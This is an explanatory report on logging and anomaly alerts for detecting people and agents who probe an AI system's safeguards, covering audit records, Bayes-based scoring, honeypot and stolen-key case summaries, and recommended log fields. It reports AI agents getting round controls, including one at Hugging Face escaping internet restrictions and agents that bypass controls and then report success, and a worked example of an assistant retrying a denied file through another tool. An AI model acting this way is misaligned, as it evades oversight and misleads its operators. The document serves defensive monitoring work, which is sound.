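# Logging and anomaly alerts for detecting attempts to probe an AI system's defences

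## What is being watched, and for what

Organisations that run AI systems keep an interaction log, a time-ordered list of requests, the system's answers and actions, and the decisions of its safeguards. Security staff search the log, mostly with automatic rules and statistical tests, for people or programs that are testing the system's limits. A flag marks part of the log that a rule or test has classified as suspicious, and an alert is a flag sent to someone who must decide what to do. The practice descends from intrusion detection, a branch of computer security about forty years old, and has inherited most of that field's methods and problems.

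### One request, step by step

An agent leaves a more complicated log than a chatbot that only writes text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes an agent as a language model with tools and instructions on how to behave. A tool is an ordinary function, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message, and the agent calls these functions over many steps to carry out its task.

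Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the company's assistant to check whether claim 4417 has been paid and, if not, to email the customer a date. The insurer built the application, so it is the deployer. Another company, the provider, supplies the model. The application adds its standing instructions and a list of available tools to the request, fetches some pages from the claims handbook (a step called retrieval), and sends everything to the provider with a key, a secret string that identifies the insurer's account.

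The model cannot look up the claim itself, because it "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). It returns a tool call, which is a structured request containing a function's name and arguments, here a claim lookup with the number 4417. The insurer's code queries the database and sends the result back to the model in a new request, along with the conversation so far. The model may then produce a second tool call, for the email. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as "refusal", which is on Anthropic's list.

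A safeguard can intervene at nearly every point on this path. The term covers any control that can refuse, filter or restrict a request: the model's own refusals, content classifiers (programs that score text for forbidden matter) and plain access permissions. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tools from human review, in which the run pauses until a person or a policy approves a sensitive action. For the clerk's request, the possible refusals and the matching log events look like this:

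| Step | What can refuse | Event for the log |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk sends the request | Input check, before the model runs | Arrival or block |
| The application retrieves handbook pages | Permissions on the documents | Search, with the pages returned or withheld |
| The model processes the bundle | The provider's classifiers; the model itself | Answer, tool call or refusal |
| The application receives the tool call | Tool check; human approval | Approval or denial |
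| The database or mail server executes the call | That system's own permissions | Success or error |
| The answer goes back to the clerk | Output check | Delivery, edit or block |

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, has a draft standard with much the same list. The standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, gives separate names to invoking an agent, exchanging messages with a model, retrieval and executing a tool. The records of these steps often come from different machines, so they have to be linked. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes the usual method, in which every record carries an identifier for the whole task and each record after the first also carries the identifier of the step that triggered it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the trace, which is the linked events of one task from the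 first request to the last effect. Without the identifiers, the clerk's question, the database query and the email would be unconnected entries in separate logs.

### What counts as probing

Now suppose the clerk asks for claim 4418, which a colleague filed, and the assistant refuses. He asks again, claiming to be a supervisor, and then tries in French. Then he asks which tools the assistant has and which files it must not open. He still has nothing he could use against the colleague, but he knows more about the assistant's limits. Probing means sending requests or taking actions to learn what a system's defences allow, block or notice. The definition includes "notice" because a clerk who tries something crude and hears nothing from the security team for a week has learned that such attempts may go unnoticed.

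A completed attack differs from a probe in its result, which is that the clerk has the file. One request can be both, since a probe that gets through returns the data. Ordinary misuse differs from probing in its aim. Someone who asks the assistant for a threatening letter to a claimant wants the letter. If the model refuses and he gives up, he has broken the rules without probing anything. If he rewords the request eleven times to see which version passes, he is also probing the model's defences.

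This definition is hard to apply because it depends on purpose, which logs do not record. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, a conceptual preprint with no measurements, Brömme (2026) applies the concepts of intrusion detection to agents. He holds that a deviation from policy is not automatically an intrusion and that a finding does not establish intent. That seems right. An alert about probing is a reason to review a session, but the reviewer still has to work out what the person or program was trying to do.

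### Who might be probing

The obvious person to watch is a user with a legitimate account, like the clerk. He may be curious, malicious or annoyed at a refusal he thinks is wrong. His requests arrive under his own name, which helps an investigator afterwards.

An outsider with a stolen key or password is harder to spot, because every identity check succeeds and the requests arrive under the victim's name. The thief may also start using it soon after the theft. DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* summarises research by the security company Elastic, which confirmed 27 cases of password-stealing malware and found that the attackers logged in eight minutes after infection on average. Those cases concern credentials in general, not keys to AI services, but there is no obvious reason an AI key would take longer to use. A change in the account's habits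 can reveal the outsider, such as activity at different hours, requests on different subjects, or the use of tools the owner never touched.

The agent itself may also do the probing, even if nobody wanted anything improper. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes an agent with a goal, some tools and some access that takes an action nobody intended, such as bypassing a control, and in some cases then reports that the task went fine. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but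 was mapping out what it could do, which is close to the definition of probing given above.

Prompt injection is a mixed case, in which an outsider can plant instructions in a web page or document that an agent will later read. The agent then probes the defences for the outsider with the user's permissions, while the user's own request looks innocent.

Telling these probers apart is difficult. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an outside attacker working through an agent might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He recommends looking at what happened before and after the attempted access. The problem gets worse when employees set up agents without telling anyone. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, points out in Help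 Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026) that such agents run on the employee's credentials, so most logs show only a very busy person. His example of a giveaway is an employee who reads 400 emails in two minutes at three in the morning. Both work for companies that sell security products, and they offer professional judgement rather than measurements.

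### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

The provider receives the text of each request to the model, the tool descriptions, the results that the deployer sends back and the model's output, as well as the traffic of its other customers. It does not receive the code behind a deployer's tool, as Anthropic notes, and it learns about effects in the deployer's systems only from what the application returns. If our clerk works through claims 4418 to 4460 one by one, the provider's log holds a series of lookups, many of them ending in errors. The log may not show that he works in motor insurance or that these are all medical claims.

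The deployer has the staff directory, the permissions and the database's own log. In some products, the directory lists agents too. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes how Microsoft gives each managed agent an identity with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. But the deployer has only its own traffic. If someone tries the same trick on the assistants of forty companies, each company's log may show only one odd request, and only a provider that serves many of those companies could find the pattern.

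The division depends on where a tool runs. Anthropic executes some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and a single request from the application can set off several searches before a response comes back. The deployer then reads results that it would otherwise have produced itself. An agent's log may also leave out much of what happens on the deployer's own machines. The security vendor Sysdig claims, in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), that the operating system's kernel registers about seven processes for every action an agent logs. That figure comes from a product announcement and deserves some caution, but one logged action such as "run the tests" can start many programs. Brömme rightly concludes that an event's absence from such a log does not prove that it never happened.

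### From audit records to baselines

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) gave the idea of finding intruders in such records its standard form. Denning hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal the exploitation. Her model analyses audit records, which have six parts: who acted, what the action was, what it acted on, what error the system returned (if any), how much of some resource the action used, and when. In one of her examples, a user named Smith tries to copy a program into a library directory where he doesn't have permission to write. The attempt produces three records, for running the copy command, reading the program and writing to the library, and the last carries the error "write violation". When a safeguard in an AI system refuses a request and logs the reason, the log entry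 is a modern version of that record.

Denning's system compares new records with a profile of normal behaviour for the user or group. Such a profile is now usually called a baseline, and it may describe an account, a role or an agent. One of her tests flags a new value, such as the number of files read in a day, if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of past values. At most 1/*d*² of values can lie that far from the mean, whatever their distribution. With *d* = 4, this is 1/16, or about 6%.

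For a company with 1,000 harmless accounts, that guarantee still permits up to 62 flags a day on one measure alone. The same threshold would flag only about one harmless account in 16,000 if the data followed a bell curve, but computer activity rarely does.

By 2010, anomaly detection had been studied extensively but was rarely in daily use on real networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why in *Outside the Closed World*. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding novel ones, which is what anomaly detection requires. Errors also do more harm here than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. Normal traffic also varies enormously, good test data is scarce,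 and attackers adapt.

Their most useful point is probably what they call the semantic gap. A detector can flag unusual activity, but the analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson still thought anomaly detection could be useful, and they advised researchers to narrow the task, specify the threat they wanted to find and examine what the detector was really picking up.

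These difficulties persist with agents. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews earlier detectors and lists one, built on 35,000 synthetic traces, with a false-positive rate of 66.7%, meaning it flagged two thirds of the harmless data. That detector learned from labelled examples, so it is not anomaly detection in Denning's sense, but an analyst would still have had to read through its false alarms.

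### How AI systems differ

Smith's computer accepted a short list of commands that a program could count, but the clerk writes free text. He can phrase the same forbidden request in many ways with no keyword in common, and a harmless question can contain every word on a blocklist. Monitoring the conversation therefore requires some way to judge what the text means. Tool calls are easier to monitor because each has a function name, arguments and an outcome, much like one of Denning's audit records, so the older methods apply to them fairly directly.

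Behaviour also varies between runs. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and even a fixed random seed only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry's conventions. An agent given the same task twice may call different tools in a different order, and both runs may be fine. A baseline for an agent has to allow for this variation, so probing that stays within the allowed range may go unnoticed.

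Logs can also be checked for high speed, which reveals an agent using a person's account but is normal for an account that belongs to an agent. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from the July break-in, spread over a little less than four and a half days, according to their account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages one action every 22 seconds, so an analyst who opened an alert ten minutes after it fired would have been about 27 actions behind. In a ransomware campaign studied by Sysdig's researchers, an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds, Help Net Security reports.

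## Why failed and unusual requests suggest that someone is testing the system

The agent in that ransomware campaign could repair its login because the failed attempt gave it information. Anyone who attacks a system from outside similarly has to send requests and study the responses, because they can't read the access rules or the classifier's settings.

Someone testing a system to find its limits needs some requests to fail. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant approves small payments by itself, up to a secret limit below £1,024. A person looking for the limit learns most by requesting an amount with an even chance of approval, because either answer halves the range of possible limits. Ten such requests find the limit to the pound, and on average the assistant refuses five of them. A clerk who pays ordinary claims has no reason to be refused half the time.

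Few limits in AI systems are simple numeric thresholds. When an assistant refuses a paragraph, the prober doesn't know which part caused the refusal, so he changes a detail and tries again. The log then contains a refusal followed by near-copies of the same request. He may also ask permitted questions that few ordinary users need answered, such as which model is running.

People probing a system's defences have requests fail more often than other users do, and they ask odder questions, so a failed or odd request makes probing more likely. How much more likely depends on how often other users make such requests.

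### Intruders with stolen keys

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an early recorded intrusion involving AI services, in which someone stole cloud credentials from a vulnerable web server and had a script that could check credentials against ten AI services. The script sent the models a request that was bound to fail, rather than a real question, and the type of error showed whether the stolen account could use them. The intruder also checked whether the account logged prompts and answers.

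In this case, the intruder wanted the error. The service rejected the request as invalid and no safeguard refused it, so a detector that counts only refusals would have missed it. Sysdig, where Brucato works, published a rule that detects this error, although a programmer's typing mistake would also trigger it.

Later cases follow much the same order. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes an experiment in which the security company Entro deliberately leaked working Amazon cloud keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Strangers first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. They began with quiet lookups, such as the account's spending and available models, and then made hundreds of attempts to run models. All of those attempts failed because Entro had restricted the keys, so the experiment shows how persistent the intruders were but not how often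 they would normally fail. They also skipped an identity check that people commonly use to test stolen keys, and Cabra thinks they did so because defenders watch for it.

In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. An intruder tested an account's permissions and found the AI models blocked, then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An alert on the blocked attempts would have come before these expensive requests began, rather than partway through them as an alert on volume would have.

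Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, list another intruder's failures in detail. On 28 November 2025 this intruder, probably with help from a language model, tried to take on cloud roles (sets of permissions that an account can use temporarily) with names such as "sysadmin" and "netadmin", and at first failed. The intruder also tried accounts outside the victim's organisation, including one numbered 123456789012. It is hard to think of a business reason for that, and Brucato and Clark suspect that a language model invented the number. Unusually, this log also contained a hint of the intruder's purpose, because the intruder named some of the successful sessions "explore", "test" and "pwned".

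Attackers have since handed the testing to AI agents. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon traced a campaign that began on 3 October 2026 and disrupted it on 5 November. The agents searched for exposed AI applications, checked the keys they stole and graded each one by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Amazon learned this from the agents' working notes, which appeared in their requests to its decoy servers.

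### Scans of AI servers

A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users, which researchers put online to record who attacks it. The security company GreyNoise ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program people use to run language models on their own machines. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on these honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two network addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They tried at least 73 model endpoints, the addresses where a server accepts requests for a model.

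The honeypots received "hi" 32,716 times, more than any other message. Another common message asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the scanners chose harmless questions to find out which models answered without setting off alerts. A content classifier has no reason to refuse "hi", so this type of probing may leave no refusals. Sending the same trivial question to dozens of models reveals the probing. GreyNoise attributes the scan to a professional attacker, partly because both addresses had a history of exploiting flaws in other software.

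The honeypots also recorded a separate campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries, which tried to make servers contact outside machines. GreyNoise judged that security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws for rewards, were probably behind it. So even on a server with no legitimate users, some probing may come from people who mean no harm.

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that honeypots run by their company, Pillar Security, captured 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Machines linked to an online marketplace that sold discounted access to AI models tested the servers, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning activity. The range of network addresses that Cohen and Fogel advise readers to block includes one of the two scanners that GreyNoise recorded. Pillar Security and GreyNoise may therefore have recorded partly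 the same operation, so their totals are not independent evidence. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, an intruder may ask a model its name to help decide whether to steal the server's keys, use its paid capacity or move on.

Much of this scanning has no particular target. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web server that ran no AI services, and found roughly 200 requests meant to find such services. Some were opening messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and came from 49 different addresses. Eight months earlier, mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) had reported that GreyNoise's MCP honeypots drew no attacks specific to MCP. The two results can't be used to measure growth,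 because the servers differed and an opening message is not yet an attack. A request like this from a stranger to a public server is almost certainly a probe, but such requests are so routine that they hardly justify an alert.

### Innocent explanations

Honeypots have no honest users, so they record what probers do but not how often honest people do the same things. In a working company, a failed or odd request has several ordinary explanations.

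The simplest reason for probing an AI system is curiosity. An employee with a new assistant may reasonably ask what it can't do, and may reword a refused request because he thinks the assistant misunderstood him. This is technically probing, but he usually stops after a few tries. An authorised tester keeps going because the company has hired her to attack the system. Her log should look like an attacker's, so only a record of the authorisation distinguishes the two.

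Software faults look different from probing. A broken client (a program that sends requests on someone's behalf) may repeat the same failed request every few seconds all night, with identical wording and regular gaps. A wrongly set permission often affects a group. If six clerks in one team can't open the same folder the day after a manager reorganises the shared folders, the reorganisation is the likely cause.

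An agent with an impossible task is the hardest case. Suppose the clerk asks an agent to summarise a report in a folder that it has no permission to open. After the first denial, the agent may try another path to the file, then a different tool, then a search for copies. A prober would also vary its approach after each refusal. In IT Brew, Jon Baker of AttackIQ suggests asking whether the operations make sense given the agent's role in the organisation. That helps here because searching for copies of the report fits the task, while searching for an administrator's password doesn't. Someone should still know when an agent gets round a permission, even if it was doing honest work.

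Mooney writes in *Abusing AI interfaces* that one toxic prompt might not signal an attack but a pattern of them is worth monitoring, though this leaves open how many prompts make a pattern.

### How far a denial should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives an answer if one is willing to assume some numbers. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence from a prober ÷ chance of the evidence from anyone else)

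The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one prober's account for every 10,000 other accounts, and that safeguards deny 30% of a prober's requests and 2% of everyone else's. One denial then multiplies the odds that an account is a prober's by 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15. If the denials are independent, each further one multiplies the odds by 15 again.

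| Independent denials in a row | Odds of probing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 15 to 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 225 to 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3,375 to 10,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 50,625 to 10,000 | 84% |

One denial is weak evidence of probing, even though probers are 15 times as likely as other users to receive one. Three denials make the account worth a look, but it is still three times as likely to belong to an innocent user as to a prober.

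Allowed requests lower the probability that an account belongs to a prober. Safeguards allow 70% of a prober's requests and 98% of other people's, so each allowed request multiplies the odds by about 0.71. If an account has three denials and seven allowed requests, the probability is about 3%, compared with 25% based on the denials alone. Sequential tests, which update the odds after every request, count both denials and allowed requests.

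The result also depends heavily on how often honest users are denied. If that rate were 5% instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and three denials in a row would raise the probability of probing to only 2%. A company can estimate this rate from its own logs, but it mostly has to guess the rate for probers. The prior odds can also change, for example if the company learns that an account's key has been public on GitHub for an hour. Entro's experiment suggests that strangers have probably tried the key by then. With even prior odds and the original 2% rate, a single denial would raise the probability to 94%.

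The same reasoning covers requests that succeed. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* is a detection rule for Amazon's AI service. It looks for an account that uses a long-term key to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes. Both steps succeed, but Elastic argues that legitimate accounts rarely produce this combination because most legitimate programs there use short-lived credentials. This implies that the denominator of the likelihood ratio is small, although Elastic gives no figure for it.

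### Repeated failures and different targets

Among honest users, one denial usually makes the next more likely, so it is usually wrong to multiply the odds by 15 for each denial. The correct factor for a second denial is the chance that a prober receives it after the first, divided by the chance that an honest user does. If an honest client has lost its permission to read a file, it will be denied every time it tries, and so will a prober who keeps requesting that file. The factor is then close to 1, and a thousand repeats leave the odds at about 15 to 10,000, where the first denial put them.

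An exact repeat of a failed request may even be evidence against probing. A permission check returns the same result every time, so a prober gains nothing by asking again, while a broken client will keep resending the request for hours. Repeats after a model's own refusal are harder to interpret, because the model may accept an identical request on another run.

The intruder described by Brucato and Clark showed both patterns. The intruder tried five times to start the same type of powerful server, and every attempt failed because Amazon had no spare capacity. An honest engineer could have had the same five failures. The intruder's attempts to gain access to several administrator roles and to strangers' accounts are much stronger evidence of probing, because no single shortage or fault would easily explain them.

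Zenity's *Scanning for AI* reports that the security company recorded about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses between February and June 2026, mostly checking whether its honeypots were running. One address sent "Hi" exactly 2,619 times to each of eight models, for a total of 20,952 requests. Another tried 31 models and cycled through 40 different key values. Zenity notes that well-meaning researchers use similar techniques, but it suspects a malicious campaign. On a company's own server, the repeated greetings could come from a monitoring program stuck in a loop, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for 40 different keys.

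Failed requests for several different targets are stronger evidence of testing than repeated failures on one, because each target usually needs its own innocent explanation. If the assistant refuses the clerk access to a colleague's motor claim, a medical file and the payroll, a mistake in one folder's settings can't explain all three refusals. But an administrator who accidentally deleted the clerk's whole role would cause them all. An investigator should therefore group the failures by likely cause before counting them.

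### Probing that leaves no failures

Failed requests won't reveal an attacker who doesn't need to guess. A former employee may remember which folders the assistant can open. An outsider may have practised on another copy of the same product, so the failures are in someone else's log. A stolen account may have permissions broad enough that the attacker's exploratory requests succeed. The intruder Brucato and Clark describe had read access to many of the victim's cloud services and could survey them without guessing.

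Other intruders test keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a group, found by Google's researchers, that did this with keys collected from public code on GitHub. Once a key works, the intruder may not produce any errors. Red Sky Alliance, a security firm, says a single model call from a stolen but valid cloud identity is "indistinguishable from legitimate use". The volume of calls may reveal the thief later, but by then the bill can be large. In another case reported by Help Net Security, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars.

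Published cases probably make failures look more common than they are, because a company can only report an intruder it has noticed. The Bayes calculation can also miss intruders who make no mistakes. With the rates assumed earlier, ten allowed requests in a row reduce the odds of probing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 290,000, so such an intruder would be rated less suspicious than the average employee.

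## What an interaction log should record

An interaction log should record allowed requests as well as denied ones, and give the reason for each denial, so that an investigator can judge how suspicious a denied request is. The investigator also needs to know who acted, in what order and with whose permission, so the log should have a separate field for each.

### A request for another customer's file

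Suppose the insurer also runs a support assistant for customers on its website. Customer 208 signs in, says she is handling her mother's claim, and asks for the file of customer 731. The assistant has one tool that opens a customer's file and another that searches old letters. The log then contains six linked events:

| Event | Triggered by | Time | What happened | Safeguard's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
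| 1 | – | 14:02:07 | Customer 208 asks for customer 731's file | Input check allows it: score 0.31, limit 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 14:02:08 | The application fetches the handbook page "Acting for a relative" | Allowed |
| 3 | 2 | 14:02:09 | The model calls the file tool for customer 731 | Denied: no authority on record |
| 4 | 3 | 14:02:11 | The model calls the letter search for customer 731 and gets two letters | Allowed |
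| 5 | 4 | 14:02:14 | The model drafts an answer with an address from one letter | Output check blocks it: score 0.94, another customer's data |
| 6 | 5 | 14:02:15 | The application sends a standard apology | Allowed |

Customer 208 asked once and gave a plausible reason, so there is little evidence that she was probing. After the denial, the model tried the letter search without her asking again. The search succeeded because it ran under the assistant's own account, which can read every customer's letters. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its wide permissions for someone with narrow ones. Only the output check kept the address from the customer. An investigator should probably fix the letter search first and treat the customer's intent as a minor question.

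The investigator can only reach that conclusion if each record is fairly complete. The full record of event 4 might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11.306 UTC, by the letter server's clock |
| User | Customer 208, signed in with a password |
| Application and agent | Website chat; support assistant |
| Session, trace, event, trigger | 57; 9f2; 4; 3 |
| Versions | Model version; standing instructions, version 12 |
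| Tool and arguments | Letter search; customer = 731 |
| Result | Two letters, numbers 88 and 91 |
| Permission in force | Assistant's own account; all customers' letters |
| Verdict and reason | Allowed; no rule limits this tool |

### Who acted, and in what order

The model searched the letters two seconds after the denial, which looks like an attempt to get round the refusal. If the letter server's clock ran three seconds slow, the log would put the search before the denial, and the search would look like routine preparation. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a product that logs agents' activity, describes a partial remedy in which each running copy of the program numbers its own events. An investigator can then order one copy's events without a clock, but she still needs the clocks to order events from different copies. In the example, the "triggered by"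 field shows the order, because event 4 carries the number of event 3 and so can't have come first.

The trace identifier links these six events to each other, and the session identifier links them to the rest of the conversation. Someone who rewords a refused request eleven times in one chat produces eleven traces with one refusal each, so the investigator can see the series only by looking at the whole session. If the person opens a new chat for every attempt, the investigator has to search by user instead. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* requires a conversation identifier only when one is available, so an application that doesn't track conversations can omit it and still follow the standard.

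A record should identify the user, the application and the agent separately. If the log named only the assistant, the investigator would not know for whom the assistant had searched customer 731's letters, and if it named only customer 208, she might conclude that the customer had searched them directly.

A log should record how the system established each identity, because some are more reliable than others. In Solace's product, the user's identity comes from a login token, but the agent's name comes from the request itself, so whoever writes the request may be able to choose the name. Solace recommends writing the log in JSON, a structured text format. In a plain-text log, someone could put a line break inside a name and make the rest of it look like a genuine entry.

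Each agent also needs an identifier that stays the same when its credentials change. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a list of testable requirements from a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, calls for an agent's credentials to change on a fixed schedule. If the log identifies an agent only by its credential, the agent will seem to be a new one after every change, and any baseline of its normal activity will have to start again.

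### Which version of the system

Suppose the insurer had rewritten the assistant's standing instructions that morning, and version 12 told it to try every relevant tool before giving up. A badly worded instruction would then have caused event 4, and the same thing would probably have happened to other customers that day. If the log records the version number, the investigator can search for those customers' traces rather than risk spending the afternoon on customer 208.

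The log should also record the exact version of the model that answered. A new version may refuse more often than the old one, or phrase its tool calls differently, and a detector could flag the change as probing by hundreds of users at once. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call record should contain the type of operation and the model that the application requested. But some providers accept a general name that points to whichever version is current, so the requested name may not identify the version that answered.

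A version number only helps if someone can look up what changed. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions) and other configuration. A useful entry records the old and new values, who made the change and when. Changes to permissions, classifier limits and the list of tools should be logged in the same way.

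The log should also record changes to logging itself. A two-hour gap in the log could mean that nobody used the assistant or that someone turned logging off. An entry showing when logging was turned off would distinguish the two, provided the person who turned it off couldn't delete that entry. Companies can also have the logger write a short "still running" record every minute, so that missing records are a sign of trouble.

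### Text, documents and tool calls

The log should record the text of the request, which shows what the user wanted and how she asked. In the example, the text includes the remark about her mother, which is the best evidence that she wasn't probing. The log should also record the model's output, even if the user never received it. The draft in event 5 contained the address, so the investigator knows that the failure reached the last check.

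The log should identify each document the application retrieved, and its version, because these documents can explain behaviour that neither the user nor the developer intended. For example, the model's detour might have come from an instruction somebody added to the handbook page, "if the file is locked, search the letters". The version matters because the person who planted the line may have removed it by the time anyone looks.

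The log should record each tool call's arguments and result as well as the tool's name. The assistant may search letters thousands of times a day, so a record that it ran a search is little help to an investigator. Event 4 is suspicious because the argument was 731 while the user was 208, and she needs both values in linked records to notice the mismatch. She also needs the result to tell whether any data was disclosed. If the search had returned nothing, the insurer would only have a weakness to repair. But it returned two letters, which the application then sent to the model's provider in the next request, so customer 731's data left the insurer's systems even though customer 208 never saw it.

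TechTarget, a trade publication, says audit logs should also track the model's reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps before they act, and these can be informative, as Amazon found with the key-stealing agents' working notes. But a model's account of why it acted may be incomplete or wrong, so investigators should check it against the tool calls and give the tool calls more weight.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists installation commands among the things to log for agents. An agent that can install software can gain abilities beyond its listed tools, so a log of those tools alone would not cover everything it can do.

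### What the safeguards decided

Permissions change, so the log has to record the permission that applied at the time of each event. Once the insurer fixes the letter search, anyone who looks up the assistant's account will find that it can't read customer 731's letters, and event 4 will seem impossible. The record should also state whose permission the tool used, since the central fault in the example was that the search ran with the assistant's permission instead of the customer's.

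The log should record each safeguard's verdict with its score and the limit in force. Suppose the limit is 0.80 and someone rewords a request four times, with scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.79. A log of verdicts alone would show three blocked requests followed by an allowed one, much like the record of a user who had learned the rules. The scores let an investigator see that each rewording brought the request closer to the limit until it passed. Before lowering the limit, a company can also use past scores to estimate how many more sessions it would have flagged last month.

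Reasons for denials are most useful when recorded as codes from a short list, because a program can count codes more easily than sentences. The list might separate missing permissions, blocked content, invalid requests, exceeded quotas and technical faults. If all of these were logged as "failed", an analyst could not tell an intruder's deliberately invalid request from a shortage of servers. The user should see less detail than the log contains, since a precise explanation of a refusal helps a prober with the next attempt.

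Refusals by the model itself are easy to miss. OpenTelemetry's event format requires an error type, such as a timeout or a server fault, if the operation ended in an error. But when a model declines a request, the operation usually ends normally and returns text, so a program that counts errors would count the refusal as a success. The application needs a separate field for refusals, filled from the provider's stop reason where there is one, or from a classifier that reads the answer.

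RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* says that effective monitoring can detect near misses as well as misuse. Event 5 was a near miss. If the insurer logged only the answers it delivered, its log would show an apology, and it would have no reason to look at the letter search.

### Telling apart the users behind one key

The insurer's requests may all reach the provider under a single key. Suppose 2,000 people use the assistants and send 40,000 requests a day, of which safeguards deny 2%, or 800. If the denials are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 28. Now suppose one user sends 60 requests and safeguards deny 30 of them, when only about one denial would be expected from that user. The daily total rises by about 29, which is well within its normal variation.

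The provider can link denials to a single user only if the application labels each request with its end user. OpenAI's interface has a `safety_identifier` field for this, and Anthropic's has a `user_id` field in the request's metadata. Both fields are optional, and both companies ask for a hash or another meaningless string rather than a name or email address. The label has to stay the same across sessions. If the application generates a new one for every chat, a user with 30 denials can look like 30 users with one denial each.

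A label also lets the provider ask the insurer about one user, or block that user, without cutting off the other 1,999. The insurer should log the identifier the provider returns with each response, so staff at both companies can find the same request in their separate logs.

These labels are less useful when a key is stolen, because whoever holds the key writes the label. A thief can leave the label out, copy an existing one or invent a new one for each request. But if the insurer's application has labelled every request for a year, a sudden run of requests without labels suggests that another program is using the key.

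### What the published guidance covers

The main security documents recommend that organisations log AI activity, but they differ greatly in detail and give conflicting advice on whether to keep conversation text.

| Document | What to record | Text of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Inputs and outputs; for agents, also intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity | Yes |
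| OpenTelemetry events | Type of operation; error type after an error; conversation identifier if available | Optional |
| OWASP draft | Time, user, session, model and system-prompt versions, token count, hash of the input, safety-filter decisions | After a security event, or with consent and a legal basis |
| ETSI | System and user actions; changes to system prompts and configuration | Not specified |

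The ATLAS entry "AI Telemetry Logging" (AML.M0024) links logging to particular attacks. For instance, it recommends logging an agent's tool calls to detect malicious ones, and requests to AI services to detect attempts to extract data. It adds that logging may deter intruders who want to remain unnoticed. Brucato's case gives this some support, since the intruder there checked whether the account logged prompts and answers. But that check also means that an account without logging may attract the same intruder.

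OWASP has released version 1.0 of its standard, which has 191 requirements at three levels of strictness and a chapter on monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. OWASP recommends at least the middle level for most systems in real use. The field list in the table comes from *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a draft written before that release. It is the most specific of these lists and puts the basic fields at the lowest level, which means every AI system should have them. Guidance has grown quickly since *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, part of an early OWASP standard for applications built on language models, which had only two requirements and named no fields.

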